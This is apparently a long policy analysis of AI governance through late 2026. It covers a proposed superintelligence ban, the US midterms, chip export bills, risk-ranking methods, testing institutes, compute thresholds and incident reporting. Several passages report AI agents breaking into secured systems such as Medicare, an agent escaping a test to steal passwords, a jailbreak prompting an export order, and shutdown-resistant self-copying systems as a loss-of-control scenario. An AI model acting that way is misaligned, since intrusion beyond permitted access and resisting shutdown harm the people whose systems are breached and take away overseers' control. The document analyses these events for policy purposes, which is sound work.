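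The effect of the proposed ban depends heavily on how it defines superintelligence. The criteria include speeding up AI research, getting into secured systems without permission and continuing to run when a person tries to shut the system down. If meeting one criterion were enough, the ban could cover models already in use, since OpenAI's agents had broken into secured systems. The ban might apply too late if a system had to meet all of them, because by then the system could be very hard to stop.

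### The midterm elections

In the elections of 3 November, Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44. In an exit poll, 56 per cent of voters considered AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Two years earlier, Battiston and colleagues had concluded that parties had little to gain from campaigning on AI.

The poll asked about AI and data centres together, so a voter worried about electricity bills could give the same answer as one worried about losing control of AI. Voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres, which suggests that land, water and power mattered a lot to them. Congress responded to those concerns first. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on energy and building permits that would direct the federal energy regulator to protect customers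 from data centres' power costs.

AI companies and their critics both spent money on politics. Butler claimed in *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist* (Butler, 2025) that the industry had put hundreds of millions of dollars into political committees that year. After the election, more than 50 advocacy groups wrote to Democratic leaders, accusing Leading the Future, an industry-backed political committee, of spending millions to prevent regulation. Bolden reports in *50+ Advocacy Groups Urge Schumer And Jeffries To Freeze Big Tech Allies* that the groups wanted congressional committee chairs who would refuse such money and oppose preemption of stronger state laws. These figures come from the industry's opponents, and the election result does not show how many votes the money changed.

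Donations may also have come from companies that favour safety rules. Mesa (2026), in *Democrats’ AI Dilemma*, describes an AI program that an aide to Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, built to draft political messages. In September its output recommended hearings "rather than a bill" and suggested that Jeffries avoid repeating a former Anthropic researcher's warnings, given the company's donations to Democrats. Jeffries's office said he had not known about the program or used its material.

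Jeffries was due to become Speaker in January and had not ruled out a select committee on AI, which could examine the whole subject instead of leaving it divided among eight committees. Lau and colleagues report that some incoming chairs lobbied against the idea to protect their own committees' powers. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen had supported a joint committee of both chambers, but he lost the Democratic leadership contest to Chuck Schumer on 1 December. Schumer had not said where he stood on the proposal. Even with a select committee, bills might still be divided among the existing committees, because it could only investigate and make recommendations unless the House gave it power over legislation.

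The new majority could investigate, and *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) collects many promises from Democrats to do so. Passing a law would be harder. Most bills need 60 votes to get through the Senate, so Democrats would need at least four Republicans. If Trump vetoed the bill and every member voted, they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives to override him. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's frontier law, will join the House in January and wants federal safety requirements with independent verification.

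### Why chip controls moved faster

Congress had been much slower to agree on AI models than on the chips that run them. In 2025 the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American buyers priority for advanced chips, nearly became part of the annual defence bill. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lobbied against it with White House support, and negotiators removed it. That December the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers.

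Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, has faced allegations of helping restricted chips reach China.

Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that by 3 December the congressional leaders responsible had agreed to attach three chip bills to the final defence package. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of chips more advanced than the H200 to China for at least 18 months and restrict Chinese companies' remote use of such chips. The Chip Security Act would require a way to track exported chips. The Match Act would tighten controls on chipmaking equipment.

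All three bills existed before Huang's admission, and negotiators changed them little. The tracking bill closely matched the allegations about Megaspeed, but the scandal had little to do with chipmaking equipment. The bills also had advantages over the FRONTIER Act. Export control is already a federal matter, so nobody had to bargain over state laws, and members of both parties supported limits on China. Attaching the bills to defence legislation that Congress passes every year gave them a better chance of a vote. That route was not enough on its own, since it had failed for preemption and the GAIN AI Act in 2025. The scandal probably made the difference for chips, though the election may also have weakened the White House's influence.

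Even these bills were not yet law. The House had passed its version of the defence bill in July, but Senate Democrats had blocked debate on the Senate version in a dispute over military action in Iran and the level of spending, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. As of 4 December, negotiators expected to release a combined text within days, which both chambers would still have to approve. The House version would also create a programme for reporting AI incidents, but only for systems that the Defense Department develops, buys or uses.

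## What the cases show about which AI risks get attention and priority

In these cases, governments took between three days and several years to act on an AI risk, and Congress had still not acted by early December 2026.

| Case | What raised the risk | Weighed against | Who decided | Response | Time from trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 2023 | GPT-4 and warnings from researchers and company heads | danger of regulating too early | prime minister | summit and testing institute | about 8 months |
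| British risk register | routine review, which first mentioned AI in 2023 | other hazards | officials | chronic risk, no score | no score after 3 years |
| EU rules on general-purpose models | ChatGPT, after earlier work in the Council | competitiveness of European developers | Parliament and Council | binding duties | 12 months to a deal, 44 to enforcement |
| California's frontier law | expert warnings of May 2023 | innovation and the state's AI industry | legislature and governor | a veto, then a disclosure law | 28 months |
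| AI companions in China | an American suicide and worries about addiction | growth of companion services | five agencies | binding measures | about 10 months from the first official listing |
| Fable 5 order | a jailbreak found at Amazon | no published weighing | Trump administration | export order against one company | 3 days from release |
| White House accord | calls to slow AI down | fear of falling behind China | Trump and six companies | voluntary promises | 17 days from Amodei's essay |
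| Medicare breach in Australia | OpenAI's email | low rating of the impact | prime minister | taskforce and investigation | 14 days from the email, 97 from the breach |
| US Congress | agent intrusions of July 2026 | dispute over state laws | committees and party leaders | bills, but no vote | none after 4½ months |

Some of these intervals depend on which event we count from. Britain's response came about eight months after GPT-4's release, but five years after a House of Lords committee first proposed a global summit. Triggers are easy to pick in hindsight, so small differences in the last column mean little.

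### How the three theories fare

The large differences in speed fit Baumgartner and Jones's idea of friction. Presidents, ministers and agencies acted within days or months, while measures that needed votes in several bodies took years or had not passed. But in California and Brussels delay produced milder laws, whereas the theory predicts a large change. A defender of the theory could reply that the large change is still to come, and nobody can yet disprove that.

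Kingdon's point about ready-made solutions fits the cases better. Britain already had a funded taskforce, the EU had a draft act, the White House had export controls, and the main bill in Congress was older than the attack its sponsors cited. But SB 1047 and the British bill to prohibit superintelligence were also ready, and neither became law. A finished text apparently helps a government act quickly once it wants to. The Chinese companion rule fits less well, because regulators wrote it after listing the danger and needed no election or domestic scandal to open a policy window.

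Sabatier expected large changes to follow shocks such as elections. Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office, which is a clear example. However, without any change of party, Sunak turned his attention to extreme risks and Trump later brought the intelligence agencies into model testing. Labour promised binding rules, won an election and then did not pass them. In the British and American reversals, the capabilities of new models seem to have mattered more than the result of the last election.

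All these tests are fairly easy for the theories to pass, because in most of the cases a government did something. A risk that no official ever took up would not appear in the table.

### The public that Perry and Uuk did not expect

Perry and Uuk thought in 2019 that few people would organise around AI risks that seemed remote, abstract or uncertain. By 2026 actors, trade unions, parents' groups and people living near data centres had organised around AI, and more than half of American voters said in an exit poll that AI and data centres were a major factor in their vote. But most of these groups organised around harms that affected their own lives. Researchers, company staff and a few campaign groups still did most of the work on the risk of losing control of AI.

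Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that warnings of extinction have not produced sustained public mobilisation. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and cannot connect the danger to their own lives. In tests with 1,063 respondents, they found support for messages about jobs, relationships and mental health instead. The tests measured reactions to messages, not whether people would join a campaign, and were done before the agent intrusions of 2026.

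The prediction was therefore largely right about extreme risks and wrong about nearer ones. Which risks get attention can also change. Perry and Uuk describe how campaigners against autonomous weapons got little coverage for "armed quadcopters" until they renamed them "slaughterbots" and released a short film. The intrusions may have similarly drawn attention to loss of control, since a break-in at Medicare is much easier to picture than a superintelligence.

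### How governments weighed the risks

Britain's risk register scores hazards explicitly, which lets officials compare very different dangers. But this approach leaves out benefits and works poorly for harms that have no record. The EU relies more on legal categories. Once legislators have put a use of AI in a tier, companies and courts do not have to weigh it again, but the tiers preserve the drafters' view of whose harms matter. Fry (2025) argues in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* that the way these laws construct and calculate risk reproduces existing inequalities.

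*From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) makes a different criticism, that such laws treat harm as a property of a single system with a simple path from cause to effect. Suppose ten employers buy different recruitment tools built on the same model. Each tool might pass its own test, yet all ten could reject the same candidates for the same bad reason, which a regulator checking one tool at a time would miss.

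Thresholds are easy to apply, but they leave out incidents that fall just below them. The Hugging Face attack injured nobody, so California did not require a report. Bargaining can take account of factors that no formula includes, but people without a vote or a lobbyist usually have little influence on the result. It can also make action on one issue depend on settling another. The FRONTIER Act stalled mainly because of a dispute over the powers of the states, an issue that has little to do with how dangerous the models are.

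Executive judgement is the fastest method and the hardest to check. The officials who stopped Fable 5 may have weighed the danger well, but they didn't publish their evidence or the considerations they weighed against the danger.

These methods all contain a choice about how much each consideration should count, and Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026), in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, try to bring that choice into the open. They score a set of policies with a formula:

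F = αM − βC + γD

M is the expected reduction in harm, C is the cost, and D measures how much members of the public want the policies. The policymaker chooses the weights α, β and γ. For political manipulation by AI, members of the public suggested 31 measures, which allow just over two billion combinations, so the researchers used a search algorithm to find good ones. With equal weights, the algorithm chose a few cheap, popular measures, such as having news publishers disclose their use of AI. Putting more weight on reducing harm produced a much longer and more varied list.

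These results show that two officials who agreed on all the estimates could still choose very different policies. As Barnett and colleagues also note, earlier research found that ranking risks depends heavily on interpretation, because harms such as violations of human rights are hard to measure. The results cannot establish which policies work, because a language model estimated the reduction in harm by judging stories written with and without the policies, and the researchers estimated the costs themselves.

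### What official documents emphasise

Official documents give a broader view than a handful of cases. The oldest evidence, now mainly of historical interest, is Schiff's study of 63 American federal strategy documents from 2016 to 2020. Schiff coded about 2,300 pages by paragraph. Innovation and ethics came up almost equally often, in 59 and 57 documents respectively, but nearly 96 per cent of the events mentioned and 84 per cent of the statistics concerned matters such as the economy, military competition or technical progress. Warnings from famous people such as Stephen Hawking hardly appeared. Schiff did the coding alone, so the study could not measure whether a second reader would have agreed.

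Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, found a similar imbalance in the American states. They searched for AI committees in all 50 states, found 31, and analysed the 18 that had published reports. They compared the risks in those reports with the AI Risk Repository, a list compiled from academic research. The committees emphasised benefits more than risks. They usually discussed risks briefly and one at a time, while researchers pay more attention to how a system interacts with the people and institutions around it. The imbalance and the lack of detail seem more worrying than the risks they left out, because a committee has no duty to cover everything on an academic list.

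In *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation*, Iluobe and Selvan (2026) read 35 speeches, press releases and other statements issued between 2023 and 2026 by ten African governments and the African Union. They also graded national strategies from thirteen countries, although their introduction mentions twelve. They rated the emphasis on development as high in all thirteen strategies and the emphasis on safety as low in six. Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, expressed this priority when he said, "Our slumber worries me more than AI." When governments did discuss safety, they mostly meant disinformation, privacy, bias, cybersecurity and jobs. They paid little attention to the concentration of power or the dangers of more advanced systems.

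One explanation is that safety is a luxury for governments short of money for health, schools and electricity. Iluobe and Selvan partly accept this but point out that some harms have already occurred. During Kenya's 2022 elections, altered audio clips and automated accounts helped inflame ethnic tensions. Their argument is persuasive for such harms but weaker for loss of control, because a country that does not develop frontier models can do little about them alone, though it still has an interest in how other countries regulate them. The sample probably makes governments look more optimistic than they are, since it includes only occasions when AI was the main subject, and the researchers had to leave out some material because of language.

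An analyst working alone scored 21 governance documents, including the EU AI Act, the Bletchley Declaration and several companies' safety policies, on their coverage of 29 types of risk. A score of 0 meant no mention, 1 a mention, 2 specific provisions, and 3 provisions with enforcement. The average was 0.64, although one might expect laws and safety frameworks to give risk more weight than strategies and speeches, which are partly promotional. Average scores were highest for keeping AI systems under control (1.04) and lowest for economic risks (0.30).

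The average makes coverage look worse than it is. If one law scored 3 on every risk and the other 20 instruments scored nothing, the average would be only 0.14, even though every risk would have an enforceable rule. A second scorer might also have graded the texts differently. The pattern across risks is more informative. Anthropic's policy scored 2.3 on control but 0.3 on economic risks. The analyst argues that institutions govern with the tools they already have, whatever the size of the risk. Developers know how to test a model, but nobody has an established way to regulate its effect on employment. The White House's use of export controls against Fable 5 fits this explanation, as does Britain's preference for a testing institute over a new law.

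The control scores differ from the findings of the African study, in which extreme risks hardly featured, because the analyst chose the 21 instruments partly for their relevance to frontier AI. Extreme risks get a lot of attention in the few places that build or test frontier models, and very little in most others.

### Whether extinction crowds out present harms

Because attention is scarce, people have long argued about how much of it the risk of extinction should get. Critics say that worrying about a speculative catastrophe takes time away from people whom AI is already harming, and that this suits the companies that cause the harm. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a *Nature* editorial that told its readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a British parliamentary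 committee thought apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and should not distract policymakers, but accepted that a catastrophe could not be ruled out. The article adds that rich countries' concern with extinction can make them overlook people suffering elsewhere.

The other side replies that attention to AI can grow. Someone who starts to worry about extinction may read more about AI and become more worried about bias too. Perry and Uuk thought influence could also run the other way, because people who work on near-term problems gain contacts and credibility they can later use when working on extreme ones.

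Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the critics' claim that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, two in the United States and one split between the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, others read about present harms or benefits, and a control group read none. In the first and third experiments, the extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, which participants still thought more likely than extinction.

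One result pointed the other way. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This result narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses, and the third and largest experiment did not reproduce it. The evidence against a large distraction effect is therefore fairly good, at least when people have read only one set of headlines.

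It does not settle the question for legislators, because a member of the public can be very worried about both extinction and bias, while a committee chair with time for one hearing or a minister with room for one bill has to choose. A more relevant experiment would send some legislators material on extinction and test whether this made them less likely to attend a briefing on discrimination.

The cases give the critics some support. Britain's testing institute stopped working on bias when it concentrated on security, and the drafters of the EU's code of practice moved discrimination from the compulsory list of risks to the optional one. But the EU delayed its rules on recruitment and welfare because the standards were late and companies wanted relief, neither of which had much to do with talk of extinction. China made a binding rule on emotional dependence, a present harm, but not on loss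 of control. Extreme risks seem able to displace present ones within one body that has a limited staff and remit, but there is much less evidence that they do so across a whole government.

### Ranking by urgency and consequences

The World Internet Conference's November 2026 report proposes a way to divide attention between such different risks. Its writing group came from Renmin University, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences and the conference's own staff. The report leaves out military uses of AI.

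The method assesses a risk's urgency and its potential consequences. Urgency depends on how much harm is already happening, how fast it spreads and how little time there is to intervene. Potential consequences depend on how many people the harm could reach, how long it would last and whether anyone could reverse it. Both are qualitative judgements, with no numerical thresholds, and each combination of urgency and consequences has its own response.

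| | Limited consequences, easy to correct | Widespread or lasting consequences |
|---|---|---|
| **More urgent** | contain the harm quickly | test before release, and keep ways to intervene |
| **Less urgent** | routine management and review | long-term monitoring and early adjustment |

Fraud with cloned voices is fairly easy to classify. Since April 2025 the FBI has recorded campaigns in which attackers used AI-generated voices to pose as senior American officials. The harm is already happening, a criminal can repeat the same fraud thousands of times, and a bank may have only hours to stop a payment. Each fraud usually affects a limited number of people. Under the method, the recommended response is therefore a quick one, in which platforms and institutions share reports, warn likely targets and help victims.

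Loss of control falls into more than one category. An agent that escapes from a test and steals passwords belongs with fraud, because this has already happened and the victims could repair most of the damage. A system that copied itself widely and that nobody could shut down would have widespread and perhaps permanent consequences. Its urgency is open to dispute, because nobody has recorded such an event, but there might be almost no time to intervene once it began. Officials who judge the urgency to be low need only monitor the risk, while those who judge it to be high should require tests before release and may have to delay a model. The conference's report favours caution before release for advances that could lead to superintelligence.

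The method can put different forms of one risk in different boxes, which is an advantage over Britain's register, which treats AI as a single chronic risk. But it has no separate place for probability, so a catastrophe with a one-in-ten chance could get the same response as one with a one-in-a-million chance. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) offers a partial defence of this. It finds loss-of-control scenarios only weakly plausible, yet argues that governments cannot rely on probabilities alone when the evidence is incomplete and the possible losses are so lopsided. This is a good argument for more research and testing, which cost little compared with a catastrophe, but a weaker one for keeping a useful model off the market, since almost any imaginable disaster could justify that if its probability did not matter.

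Urgency is also hard to measure. The OECD's monitor recorded about 2,700 AI incidents and hazards in 2024, about 4,600 in 2025 and more than 4,600 in the first eight months of 2026. It collects them from press reports, so a risk that journalists cover heavily will look more urgent than one that companies keep to themselves. Officials who relied on such a count in the summer of 2026 would have missed the Medicare breach, which happened in June but did not become public until late September.

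## What the cases show about designing institutions

A government that decides to act on an AI risk usually gives the work to an office, and many policies fail at that point. Perry and Uuk describe the research on implementation as generally pessimistic about whether policies bring about the social changes they aim for. They take five conditions for success from a 1979 article by Paul Sabatier and Daniel Mazmanian:

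- The policy rests on a sound theory of how to get people to behave as intended.
- Its directives are unambiguous.
- Its leaders are skilled at management and politics, and committed to its goals.
- Organised groups, key legislators and the courts support it throughout.
- Other policies and economic changes do not push it far down the list of priorities.

A later article by Sabatier and Mazmanian adds adequate money, clearly ranked goals and few veto points.

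California's SB 53 is weakest on the first condition. The state can sue a large developer that breaks its own safety framework, which should make companies keep their promises. But a company can reduce its legal risk by promising less. The British institute's approach assumes that testers will find a danger before release and that the developer will fix it. This works only if the developer gives the testers access and acts on what they find.

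Clear directives on AI are hard to write. Perry and Uuk contrast AI risk with noise pollution, which officials can easily identify and manage. When Chinese agencies left "continuous emotional interaction" undefined, large companies closed services that were still legal for adults. A vague rule can therefore lead to too much caution as well as too little. A clear rule may still be the wrong one. California's definition of an incident was clear enough for an official to say that the Hugging Face attack fell outside it.

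CAISI, the American testing centre, has had trouble keeping a leader. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), the government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of CAISI's parent institute has been acting director since.

Some measures have more organised support than others. Sam Liccardo, a Democratic congressman from Silicon Valley, told Saxena that both large developers and safety advocates already backed disclosure and outside audits. Stable priority is rarer. The EU, for example, postponed its rules on high-risk uses after giving competitiveness more weight. Its rules on general-purpose models probably come closest to meeting all five conditions, since they set binding duties and took effect on time, but the office that enforces them may be too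 small.

### Five bodies compared

Four of the five bodies in the table below exist or have a basis in state law. The fifth was a proposal for an independent AI regulator that would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission. The Trump administration considered it in July 2026, after developers had complained about the June export order. Eastland and Cook report in *US considers creating Finra-like watchdog to vet advanced AI models* that the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, helped develop the plan. It was modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private, industry-funded organisation that polices American brokers under government supervision.

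Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published a similar design that month. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* describes a body that would test models for cyber, biological and deception risks. At first, developers would submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could sell it in the United States.

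| Body | Powers over developers | Access to models | Money and staff | Independence | Who can abolish or redirect it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | none | by agreement | about $80 million a year, before new Budget money | part of a government department | ministers |
| US CAISI | none | by agreement | $10 million a year, no permanent director | part of the Commerce Department, with informal reporting to the White House | president or commerce secretary |
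| EU AI Office | information requests, tests, restrictions and, through the Commission, fines | legal right | planned resources that Pour Demain judged inadequate | part of the Commission | Commission can reorganise it, but removing the powers takes a new EU law |
| Private auditors recognised by states | none of their own | set by contract or state law | fees, probably from the companies they assess | California requires independence from the company | state legislatures, or Congress through preemption |
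| Proposed US body (Hassabis's design) | none at first, later a test that models must pass | voluntary at first | paid for by developers | board with an independent majority | unsettled |

The British institute has money and early access to some models, but it cannot make a developer act on its findings. The AI Office can, but it may have too few staff. CAISI lacks both the AI Office's powers and the British institute's money. ABC News reports that its budget is about one-eighth of the British institute's, and Congress has never formally authorised it, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*.

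The British institute has no statute of its own either, yet it has survived a change of governing party and two changes of prime minister. Ministers narrowed its work but kept it and gave it more money. Even without a statute, then, such a body can last if successive governments think it is useful to them, as British ministers apparently did when they wanted influence over an industry based mostly abroad.

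The administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. It renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence in October 2026. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Critics told ABC News that the White House might alter or mute the centre's findings to please the industry, while others thought the move could bring the centre more attention and money. The centre had already stopped publishing its evaluations by August, so the transfer cannot have started the secrecy. If the centre resumed publishing, including results that embarrassed American companies, the critics' case would be much weaker.

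Private auditors could supply expertise that governments lack. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes this model, wants licensed verifiers to compete and improve their methods, and wants the government to be able to revoke the licences of those that do poor work. But a developer choosing among competitors may prefer a lenient one. The state could reduce this problem by assigning auditors to developers, or by collecting the fees and paying auditors from a common fund. Auditors' access to the company matters as much as how they are paid. The Great American AI Act draft would have given them full access to a company's records, staff and systems, according to Broadband Breakfast.

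An industry-funded regulator could pay higher salaries than a government department and would not need a new appropriation every year. But *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (Steele, 2026) concludes from the history of finance that such bodies can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight. A private body with power to block products would also face a constitutional challenge in the United States, where courts limit how far the government can hand its powers to private organisations. The legal scholar Kevin Frazier examines this problem in a paper summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026). TechCentral also points out that Hassabis did not explain how an American body would make Chinese developers submit their models.

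Dario Amodei of Anthropic preferred a federal agency like the one that certifies aircraft, with statutory power to block unsafe models. His agency and Hassabis's body might run similar tests. But a public agency would answer to Congress and the courts for blocking a model, whereas a private board's accountability would depend heavily on who appointed its members. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that such design choices will decide whether a FINRA-style regulator works.

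### Capture, thin expertise and reversal

Oversight can weaken when firms pay the organisations that assess them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the credit-rating agencies that graded their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top grades to many securities that later failed. An AI auditor that depends on a few developers for most of its income would have a similar incentive to be lenient. No comparable failure of an AI audit is on record, but there are signs that auditors depend on developers. METR and Redwood Research could investigate the Hugging Face attack only within limits they had agreed with OpenAI.

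Regulatory capture is more likely when officials cannot assess a model themselves and have to rely on the company's account of it. Frazier argues that existing government systems are not suited to detecting the risks of advanced models or judging developers' safeguards. The clearest example is CAISI, which has $10 million a year to examine products from some of the world's richest companies. ABC News compares AI testing with the work of the federal road safety agency, which runs its own crash tests and publishes the results. That agency can test a car without the manufacturer's help, whereas testing an AI model before release usually requires the developer to provide access.

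CAISI also shows how an election can redirect an institution without abolishing it. It began under Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, removed "safety" from its name and said that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* describes a new emphasis on competitiveness, foreign AI threats and resisting other countries' regulation. But the centre kept its voluntary agreements and its work on cyber, biological and chemical risks, which the administration found it needed a year later.

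The next reversal may favour stricter rules. Keith (2026), in *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections*, expects the Democrat Frank Pallone to take over the House committee that holds the FRONTIER Act's safety provisions. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats also gained six governorships in November. Another reversal may not reassure people who want lasting institutions, because a developer that expects the rules to change every few years has less reason to invest in complying with them.

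### What should trigger a developer's duties

Lawmakers like compute thresholds because a developer can predict before training whether the law will apply. But developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. Suppose a developer needs just over 10^26 operations, barely enough to fall under California's law, to train a model that can help design a pathogen. If the computing needed for the same ability falls threefold a year, a competitor could match the model two years later with 10^26 ÷ 3², or about 1.1 × 10^25 operations. The law would not cover the new model, even though it would be just as dangerous. If the requirement fell sixfold a year, the competitor would need only 10^26 ÷ 6², or about 2.8 × 10^24 operations.

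| Years after the first model | Operations needed if the requirement falls threefold a year | If it falls sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |

The EU's lower threshold of 10^25 only delays the problem. A model with the same ability would drop below it after about 25 months at the threefold rate and about 15 months at the sixfold rate. If the first model's computing cost $100 million and the price per operation did not change, the version made two years later would cost about $11 million at the threefold rate or $2.8 million at the sixfold rate. Many more organisations could therefore afford to build the model once the rule no longer covered it.

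A fixed computing threshold still covers the newest models as long as leading developers keep using more computing. This is useful because nobody yet knows what those models can do. The threshold misses models that reach older abilities with less computing, and how much that matters depends on how quickly society can adapt to those abilities. Two years may be long enough to repair many of the software flaws that a model can find, but developing and distributing vaccines against every pathogen a model might help design would be much harder.

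One remedy is to lower the threshold automatically each year, but the legislature would have to guess the rate. If it assumed a threefold fall a year and the real one was sixfold, the threshold would be four times too high after two years. A falling threshold would also cover more and more harmless models. Another remedy is to let an agency adjust the law's coverage. The European Commission can already designate a model below the threshold, whereas California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the legislature.

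A revenue threshold is easy to check and spares small companies the cost of compliance. Scott Franklin, a Republican co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, defended its tiers, saying "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way", as quoted in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). But revenue is a poor guide to how dangerous a company's models are, so the FRONTIER Act has good reason to count spending on AI development as well.

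Rules based on capability come closest to targeting what governments worry about. Such a rule would cover the cheap pathogen model as well as the expensive one, but someone has to test a model before anyone knows whether the rule applies. A developer might avoid running a test that could bring it new duties. Tests can also miss dangers they were not designed to find. The NSA's cyber test, for example, would not detect skill with pathogens.

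It seems best to combine a compute threshold with testing by a public agency. The threshold can give an early presumption that a model needs attention, while the agency tests suspicious models below it and designates the dangerous ones. The agency would need skilled testers, so this approach would suit the British institute's expertise better than California's present arrangements. Developers would also look for ways around it, and *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* warns that companies may divide or relabel systems to avoid a regulatory category without making them safer.

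### Reporting incidents

A broad duty to report would let officials learn from failures before anyone dies. The main objection is that a small agency could receive so many minor reports that it would miss the serious ones. This is plausible given how many organisations OpenAI alone had to notify. Companies also worry that a report could reveal a security flaw before anyone has fixed it, or be used as evidence in a lawsuit.

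These objections support different levels of reporting better than they support California's narrow definition. Developers could send a short, confidential notice of every unauthorised intrusion and a full report only on serious ones. The agency could publish totals and warn affected governments abroad. Such a warning might have helped Australia.

Reporting deadlines matter less than people often assume, because a deadline that starts at discovery would not have shortened the longest delay in the Medicare case and could make a company less keen to look for problems. A reporting law therefore needs to require developers to monitor agents and keep records, and to penalise a developer that fails to notice what it could have found in its own logs. The White House's Super Intelligence Force is reviewing how AI companies report breaches and hacks, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming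 SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

### Stopping a release

The case for an emergency power is strongest for models that anyone can download, because the government cannot recall every copy after release. It therefore needs to know about a dangerous model before release, and a law that requires a report only on the day of release gives it very little time to act.

The case against this power is that officials can be wrong, or can use it to help a favoured company. The June order against Anthropic, for which the government published no evidence, shows why people worry about this. Delay also has a cost. If a model would be worth $20 billion a year to society, a provisional order of 45 days, the limit in the FRONTIER Act, would cost about $2.5 billion. If the feared disaster would do $1 trillion of damage, the order would have to reduce the chance of it by more than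 a quarter of a percentage point to be worthwhile on average.

Nobody can estimate such a chance precisely, so the procedure matters. The FRONTIER Act's requirements for stated reasons, time limits and a hearing seem better than improvised export controls. Fathom supports the bill but wants officials to be able to make a company close a known safety gap before a catastrophe is imminent. This would be a good addition, because an agency whose only tool is a ban may wait too long to use it. The European Commission already has this kind of power.

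### Sunset clauses and scheduled reviews

A sunset clause makes a law expire on a set date unless the legislature renews it. In Kingdon's terms, it creates a predictable policy window, so legislators do not have to wait for an accident to reconsider the rules. It can also make a compromise possible. The Great American AI Act draft paired federal safety duties with a freeze on some state laws, and both would have ended after three years.

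Opponents of a law with a sunset clause only have to prevent a vote for it to expire. Congress often fails to act on AI even when many members want to, so expiry could become the likely result whatever the evidence showed. Three years may also be too short to learn much. With audits every six months, each large developer would have had about six audits before the duties expired, and the auditors themselves would have been new to the work. Few firms would train specialists for a market that might disappear so soon.

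A scheduled review keeps the law in force while officials examine it. California requires annual recommendations on its definitions, which is safer than automatic expiry but easier for legislators to ignore. A legislature could address this by requiring a public vote on the recommendations. Expiry seems better suited to emergency powers and limits on state laws, where the people affected have good reason to demand fresh justification. Review without expiry seems better for basic duties such as keeping records and reporting intrusions.

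### Outputs and outcomes

Governments can point to many outputs, including published safety frameworks, model tests, information requests and a series of scientific reports, but there is far less evidence that these have reduced harm. Perry and Uuk warn that when a policy's goals are vague, officials can draw different conclusions from the same results. For example, an agency told to "promote safe AI" could claim success in almost any year.

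The best available evidence is about how companies behave. OpenAI told New South Wales about a hack much sooner than it had told the Australian government about the Medicare breach. Anthropic reported that its new classifier blocked nearly all attempts to use the jailbreak that prompted the June order. These are improvements, but the evidence of faster disclosure comes from two incidents, and the classifier result comes from Anthropic's own test.

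*From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* argues that compliance can rise while harm shifts to places that regulators watch less closely. In China, for example, a count of deleted companion chatbots would show a large effect even if people became just as dependent on the remaining apps. To measure dependence, regulators would have to track users as well as apps.

A law's effect on rare catastrophes is even harder to judge. If the chance of a catastrophe is 1 per cent a year and a law halves it, the chance of going ten years without one rises from about 90 per cent to about 95 per cent. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore be very weak evidence that the law worked. Comparing states would not help much either, because the same few developers supply every state and tend to follow the strictest rules everywhere.

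Events that happen more often, such as unauthorised intrusions by AI agents, would give better evidence of whether a rule works. If developers had to report every intrusion and the number of tasks their agents ran, an agency could see whether intrusions per million tasks fell after a new rule. Reported intrusions would probably rise at first as companies looked harder for them, so the agency would also need independent checks of a random sample of logs. No government had published such a measure by early December 2026.
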